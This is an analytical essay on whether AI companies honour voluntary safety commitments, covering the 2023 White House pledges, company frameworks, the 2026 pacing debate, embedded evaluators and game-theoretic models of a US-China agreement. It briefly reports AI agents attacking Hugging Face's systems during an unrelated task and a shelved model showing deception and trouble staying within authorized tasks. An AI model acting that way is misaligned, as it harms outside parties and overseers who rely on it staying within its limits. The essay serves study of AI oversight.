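In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers before release, and to report publicly what the models could and could not do. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy and run them.

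Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent, or 54 percent in the conference version. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

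This method cannot distinguish a company that ignores a promise from one that keeps it quietly. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses against theft, so some that scored zero may guard their weights well. Still, they made the promise to the public, and a company risks little by breaking a promise that outsiders cannot check.

The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack its GPT-4 model and published a long account of its risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such things. Its high score may therefore mostly reflect existing practices. Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with companies that had stayed out, so their study has the same selection problem as research on treaties.

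Transformer's earlier article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also found gaps. Several people told Transformer that the promises were still a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass laws, and because officials could see how possible policies worked in practice.

### Frameworks that each company writes for itself

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If a company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model.

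A promise to stop is much more demanding than a promise to publish a report, but each company chose its own thresholds, as the chemical firms in Responsible Care had chosen their own targets. The promise to publish did change what some companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, probably because of the deadline. The deadline made little difference to OpenAI, which told the summit that its Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 (OpenAI (2025)). Some signatories missed the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

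Companies then began to attach conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not add much to the danger. Google's framework of February 2025 made some precautions depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had included a comparable escape clause since 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave up its central promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Its executives argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

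These clauses resemble tit for tat but lack what makes it work, a response that hurts the defector. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards because a rival had none, the rival would lose nothing, and the public would face two risky systems instead of one. The clause therefore cannot deter anyone and only protects OpenAI from the sucker's payoff. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and will often have to guess.

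The companies have a reasonable defense of conditional promises. A firm that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do will probably break the promise or lose its place at the frontier, and an honest condition at least lets the public know when the promise will lapse. But the condition applies in exactly the situation the third test covers, so a conditional promise cannot show that a company would hold back under pressure.

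Some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has written a newer governance framework around that law and the European Union's AI Act. Under the California law, a company can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law also doesn't specify how a company must organize the work. In August 2026, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework and spread the team's work across other groups.

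### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone at once.

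The statement did not commit any company to anything. Its signatories included chief scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a personal comment, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, which fairly describes a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

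That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, working on an unrelated task, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
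2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He also wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allowed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

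Berkowitz records that Amodei published the essay at ten in the morning and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At half past twelve Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and at seven in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work. Nobody said how much slower the companies should go. Altman did make one promise that outsiders could check. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he called the evaluator plan a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Under that plan, the evaluators were to have offices, badges and company laptops.

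Game theorists would expect little from such statements, since a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing in public. In Ostrom's experiments, though, talk did help, especially when a group settled on a definite plan and then chose its own fines. The four executives had neither a definite plan nor fines. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

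### Competition law

On 18 September, six days after the essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they alleged that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying customers.

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. Good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that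 competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

The suit may still fail. Plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because rivals behave alike. Four executives publicly praised the same essay, which shows that they share an opinion. But Amodei's second step requires a common limit on the rate of progress, and a company's lawyers would notice the difference. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

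The companies asked for that support, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as digging a moat, business slang for shutting out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion has some basis, since an agreed slowdown would also protect the companies that are ahead. But without the exemption, a court could punish the companies for keeping an agreement to slow down but not for breaking it.

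Competition law does not explain all of the companies' failures. Any of them may lawfully delay its own model, admit evaluators or publish what it finds, and Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. The law mainly blocks joint limits, which companies in a prisoner's dilemma need because one that slows down alone gets the sucker's payoff.

### The White House Accord

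On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. It is a page of text and a page of signatures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight that companies training frontier models should set up:

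1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others

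The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties and has no penalties, though the signatories left open whether Congress might eventually write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

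Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The later Responsible Care audits had much the same weakness. Under the accord, an evaluator could certify that a company's controls work as the company intended even if the model is more dangerous than outsiders would accept. The accord sets no level of risk at which anyone must stop.

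The promise was also a small one for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that talked most about slowing down, because they had offered to bring in evaluators 17 days earlier. It may have been a bigger commitment for Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had not made that offer on 12 September. Two months is too short a time to judge whether the companies have kept the promise.

### What OpenAI held back

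The day before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

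Shelving the model comes closest to passing the third test. OpenAI gave up a finished product in the middle of a race, though no regulator had told it to. But after the Hugging Face attack, another misbehaving model might have hurt the company more than a missed release, so it probably had less to gain from breaking its own standard than it appears. The delay seems to have lasted a month or two. A company can also keep training its next model while it holds one back, so a late release does not prove that development has slowed.

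OpenAI had earlier been less careful. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. The warnings came months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

### What the evaluators could see

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had employee-like access and would publish its results. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said it brought in outsiders because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, as some of it would help criminals or competitors. Amodei had been blunter in his September essay, writing that Anthropic's own reports ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include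 and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) thought this line did more for the case against self-reporting than anything Ball had written that year.

METR published its first results three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and say where they relied on information it had to leave out. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but mostly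 have to trust its reasons for them.

A second report shows that the arrangement has some force, because in it an evaluator publicly contradicted its host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's finding about speed is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, although the comparison goes back to 2024 and cannot show whether the company has slowed since September.

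OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which study misbehavior in AI models; and Goodfire, which studies the models' inner workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the organizations' terms at length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the pilots.

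| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| **METR** | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
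| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a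 finding is unfavorable.

These limits make it harder to find the problems evaluators are looking for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before release, and the danger depends on how staff supervise it. Evaluators who see only selected records will have trouble finding a problem that nobody thought to include, and outsiders usually learn of such problems by talking with employees. Apollo concluded in September that evaluators needed the same access as employees, but two months later it accepted less and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.

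OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, though he notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone. By the first test, OpenAI kept the looser promise and has so far kept only part of the more exact one. By the second, it let assessors see unreleased models and training records, which it had not done before. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027, and the terms OpenAI offers next will show whether it will go beyond the pilot.

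### What defenders and skeptics make of this

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most developed defense of such promises. It describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are the bystanders who reward and punish companies, as merchants were at the medieval fairs. The mechanism is believable because a few hundred people can choose among the leading companies, and every company wants them.

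Most of the evidence for this mechanism, however, comes from the man whose strategy it vindicates. An independent example came in September, when Anthropic offered access to evaluators, OpenAI matched the offer within hours, and both companies then brought evaluators in. Without Anthropic's offer, OpenAI would probably have done this later or not at all. The example also shows a limit of the mechanism, since applicants and journalists notice a promise immediately but take much longer to notice that its terms have narrowed.

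Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes that a company's lead speeds up the field, though he writes that leading also helps it raise other companies' standards. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because it depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have earned.

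The skeptics' case is strongest on pace. The companies have tested more, reported more and given a few outsiders access, all of which is a fairly small burden for a leading company. Nobody has published a figure for how much such a company will slow down. The hardest promise to keep would have been to stop training if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic withdrew it before the speed-up of 2026 that now worries Amodei. The defenders can answer that the companies could not lawfully agree on a common limit, so nobody knows whether they would have kept one.

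Both leading companies now ask for legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI presented the voluntary commitments as building blocks for a federal safety framework. Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The two companies have the same commercial motive as the DNA suppliers who support compulsory screening. A law would also free them from relying on each other's promises.

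## Which of these conditions exist in frontier AI?

A federal law could hold Anthropic and OpenAI to the same speed, but Congress has no power over laboratories in China. Slowing the whole frontier would take an agreement between governments, with no authority above them to punish a breach. Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped earlier agreements last. A few companies in two countries lead the field, and they deal with one another constantly. But many breaches would be hard for outsiders to detect, and a breach might bring a far greater advantage than an extra battleship or a secret anthrax plant could. If it put one side permanently ahead, the others would have no way to retaliate.

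### Few parties, and perhaps few rounds

American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate that Finke uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. During that time, two governments could control nearly all frontier development, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty needed five governments to agree.

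CEPA, a Washington think tank, advises negotiators to keep the group small, because every additional participant makes agreement harder. It expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join, and thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start. Barrett's treaty models support keeping the group small, but they also show that outsiders benefit from the members' restraint. In AI, an outsider could also overtake the members, which Finke treats as the typical reason a member would want to leave. He recommends four months' notice, because members need time to respond and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval limits.

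The parties also expect to meet again. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each government can answer a broken promise about AI with tariffs or export controls. The companies recruit from the same pool of researchers, and the six that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly.

The number of rounds remaining is less clear, because AI has begun to speed up its own development, as METR and Amodei have both reported. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, but people in the field increasingly expect the competition to reach a turning point within a few years. If a party discounts the future by 5 percent a year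 and sees an even chance each year that the race will end, its discount factor is about 0.48, just below the 0.5 that the basic repeated game requires for cooperation.

### Staff, investors and customers

In 2008, looking back on the Asilomar conference, Paul Berg pointed out that most of the scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s worked in public institutions, so they could meet and speak freely. Nearly everyone who trains frontier models works for a company, and many own shares in it. The head of a university laboratory in 1974 could simply postpone an experiment. An AI researcher can object, sign a letter or resign, but a colleague will usually continue the training run.

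Resignations can still hurt an AI company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post, which drew 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, though he thought his company was trying its best. Amodei published his first essay on pacing three days after Coxon's post. The resignation may have hastened the essay, but Altman wrote that OpenAI had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks.

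Many people in the field share Coxon's worry. The number of frontier company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* later passed 1,300, according to the newsletter oliviahelens. But *Pacing the Frontier* leaves the mechanisms for slowing down undefined, as the Center for American Progress, another think tank, notes. A norm restrains people when they can tell who has broken it. Ellickson's ranchers knew whose cattle had trampled the garden, but people in AI have not agreed on what pace is too fast. The common belief that the race would happen anyway weakens the norm further, because someone who thinks holding back changes nothing has little reason to feel guilty about racing. Scher and colleagues write that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he thinks it would happen without him.

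Investors add pressure that Berg's colleagues rarely felt. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that before the sale the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and objects that Amodei was very worried about the race but not worried enough to delay the sale.

There is little evidence so far that shareholders punish caution. On 30 November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and to delay its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have expected the promise to cost little, since 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to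 require. Neither delay determines how much slower Anthropic's models will improve. But evaluators inside the company could check whether it kept to both, which they could not do with a general promise to be careful.

Customers seem to put the least pressure on AI companies to act responsibly. Amodei thinks job candidates reliably push companies toward responsible practices, but says customers do so only sometimes. Customers mostly pay for what a model can do, and switching to a safer company may mean accepting a weaker model.

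### What outsiders can see

Companies release their models publicly, so releases are easy to observe. Training is partly visible too, because it takes thousands of specialized chips housed in very large buildings. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies also improve their models with better algorithms and data, which require no new buildings. For this reason, Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a strict cap on the computing power used in training.

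When an AI helps design its successor, outsiders can see even less of the research. METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic was moving only because the company gave it access. For an agreement about the pace of research, a data center is therefore more like a Soviet vaccine factory, where outsiders could not easily tell what work was being done, than a shipyard, where they could see ships being built.

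### What a decisive win does to the theory

In an ordinary repeated game, a cheater gains for one period and then faces retaliation. In frontier AI, a single breach might end the game, because a government or company that raced ahead in secret could gain so large a lead that nobody could catch up or punish it.

Let w be the probability that a breach wins for good, and let W be the winner's payoff in every later period. If the breach does not win, both sides race and get P from then on. Breaking the agreement is then worth

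T + δ[wW + (1 − w)P]/(1 − δ).

Keeping it is still worth R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the agreement holds when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[P + w(W − P)].

For very patient parties δ is close to 1, so the one-time gain T almost drops out of the calculation, and the condition becomes

w ≤ (R − P)/(W − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 10, the limit on the probability of a decisive win is 2/9, or about 22 percent. Above it, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. As the probability rises toward that limit, the parties need to be more patient. With T = 5, the necessary discount factor is 0.5 if a decisive win is impossible, 0.65 if its probability is 10 percent, and 0.91 if it is 20 percent.

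Patience normally protects an agreement because a patient party cares about a long punishment, but when a breach can bring a permanent win, that party cares just as much about the long reward. Reputation also protects the agreement less, because a winner that no longer needs partners has less reason to care what they think. Finke notes that reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

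Racing may also end in disaster for everyone. If it has a 50 percent risk of leaving both sides with nothing from then on, and keeping the agreement has no such risk, the expected value of W falls from 10 to 5 and that of P from 1 to 0.5. The limit then rises to (3 − 0.5)/(5 − 0.5), or about 56 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other risks.

| Risk that racing ends in shared disaster | Highest chance of a decisive win at which very patient parties still cooperate |
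|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 100% |

At a risk of 70 percent, even a party certain of winning gains nothing by racing.

The payoffs are illustrative, and the limit is sensitive to them. If winning were worth 30 per period instead of 10, the limit with no risk of disaster would be about 7 percent. In the table, a disaster also scores 0, no worse than being cheated once in the ordinary game. Someone who scored it as −60 per period would refuse to race at a 10 percent risk of disaster, even if victory were otherwise certain. The limit also assumes that each side trusts the other to comply. A government that suspects its rival of racing has to choose between racing too and perhaps losing for good.

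### Who believes which numbers

Scher and colleagues collect several estimates of the risk. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Hubinger, in the post that Smith reproduces, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

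These numbers are alarming, but they change the decision little in the model. A risk of 10 to 25 percent raises the limit only from 22 percent to between 26 and 33 percent. The estimates also cover the overall risk from AI, and an agreement would not remove all of it. If racing carried a 25 percent risk and a slower pace still carried 10 percent, the limit would be about 29 percent.

A person can consistently think that AI might destroy civilization and still want to stay in the race, as Amodei does. He believes that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. He now wants everyone to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

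Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider the danger much greater. They think that developers are not on track to keep superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) under human control, and that losing control would plausibly lead to extinction. If they are right, the winner of the race gets nothing, and racing is irrational whatever the chance of coming first. Like the warning about mirror bacteria, their argument can restrain people who accept it, but no one else.

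Other critics doubt that anyone can win for good. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports his doubt, since the United States was the only country with one in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A lead in AI could last longer if the leader's models sped up its research more than the rival's models sped up theirs, but nobody knows whether they would.

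Bauschard also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to override all those other factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. If the risk of disaster rises with the chance of a decisive win, racing is most dangerous when it is most tempting. The limit would then rise with the temptation, though perhaps not as fast.

The two countries also face different payoffs. The United States is closer to winning, so it is more tempted to race. China is behind, so an agreement that froze the present order would be worth less to it. If China's payoff from cooperating were 2 instead of 3, it would cooperate only when its chance of a decisive win was below about 11 percent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

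The dispute about whether rivals can cooperate on AI therefore depends largely on two probabilities that nobody can measure and on the value of winning, so people who agree on all the historical evidence can still disagree about AI.

### Three possible agreements, from easier to harder

The easiest agreements would ban narrow uses of AI that neither side much wants, such as helping strangers make biological weapons. The United States and China would both suffer from an engineered epidemic, so each has its own reason to make its companies block requests for such help. The incentives resemble those behind the ban on military bases in Antarctica. But violations would be harder to see, as they are under the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke in secret because it wanted the weapons. A ban of this kind should hold as long as neither government wants what it gives up.

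A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions looks similar but is less likely to hold. A commander may come to think that a machine wins battles because it does not wait for approval, and an inspector could not easily find out afterwards who or what approved a strike.

Testing before release is harder, because it delays products that companies have already paid to build. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier models as it does airplanes. Companies would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Two states could each require this of their own companies. The closest historical case is the rule that oil tankers carry separate ballast tanks, because ports could enforce it by detaining ships. A government could likewise keep an untested model off its market, which would give companies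 that wanted customers there a strong reason to comply.

The comparison has limits. A ship has to come into port, but anyone can download a model once its developer publishes the weights. Tests also have to measure danger directly, or companies could pass them by showing that they had the right procedures, as the chemical firms did in their audits. And an unreleased model can still do harm inside the company that built it or speed up research there.

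A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be the hardest to maintain without outside enforcement. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to American companies, and a government could enforce it. Such a limit between the United States and China would be a limit on relative strength, like the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty gave Japan a lower naval ratio, much like the position Salib expects China to refuse.

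The naval powers trusted their spies and newspapers to notice a new battleship, but faster AI research would go on inside existing data centers, where it would be harder to see. A breach might also be irreversible, as in 1939, when Joliot-Curie published a paper on fission that could not be made secret again. Of the 26 agreements compared earlier, three combined a high gain from cheating with breaches that were hard to see, and all three failed. Rivals would need much better monitoring than any of those agreements had.

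### Checking compliance without trust

Researchers have begun to work out what such monitoring might look like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Inspectors must confirm that the large computing jobs a country declares are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. The proposals cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so they leave ordinary businesses and universities alone.

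| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems, and countries may have to replace insecure chips |
| **Devices that tap the data moving between chips** | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| **Sensors that measure power use and similar signs** | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
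| **Whistleblower programs** | Violations that employees know about | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inconsistencies in what employees report | People may lie without getting caught |
| **National intelligence** | Hidden data centers and other violations | Hard for third parties to check |

The technical methods depend on accounting for a data center's computing. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator lists every large job. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on a computer that both sides trust, to confirm that the list is accurate, and use power readings to estimate how much computing took place. If the confirmed jobs account for 7 million chip-hours, less than 3 percent of the total is unexplained. The operator has complied if that is too little for a banned training run.

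Inspectors could start on simpler checks immediately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips and because many small sites may soon be able to train one model together. They also favor limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that a group could still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

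A speed limit is hard to verify because chips allowed only to run existing models could still run thousands of copies of an AI that writes code and proposes experiments. The experiments would need other chips, so the restriction would slow this work without stopping it. To enforce a limit on AI-driven research, inspectors would have to know what the running models were doing, and Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model.

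If these technologies work, they could solve the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance also learns how to attack. Sealed devices could analyze a rival's code and data and report only whether the rival had kept the rule. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement is always possible under those conditions.

But the seal would have to survive a government determined to break it, and nobody has shown that it would. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack, and that without substantial further research, cheaters could probably get around the chip-based methods. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the approaches to take years to develop. Methods that rely on people are ready now, but they can be slow. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological program fled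 14 years after the treaty took effect.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how strict a full halt might have to be. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit for a training run. Outside monitored buildings, the treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 high-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025. It would also restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance with that restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, the methods whose reliability is hardest to judge. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty would be among the deepest agreements that rivals have ever attempted.

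### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed on far less. When Xi visited the United States in late September 2026, the governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI. Both planned another exchange by the end of November.

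The incident channel between the United States and China is close to a coordination problem, because neither government gains much by shutting it. If a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company in one country and attacks systems in the other, both governments will want to know quickly that the attack was not deliberate. Either may still be slow to admit an embarrassing failure.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and talked about superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

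The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unless the two governments put the agreement in writing, each can decide for itself what taking part means. The promise may still be useful if officers in both countries come to treat it as a norm, but its effect will be very hard to detect.

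Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs would test the détente. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts mutual limits. Amodei wants to negotiate with China without loosening export controls. If the United States keeps the curbs whatever China does, they may slow Chinese companies down, but they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement, because signing would not lift them.

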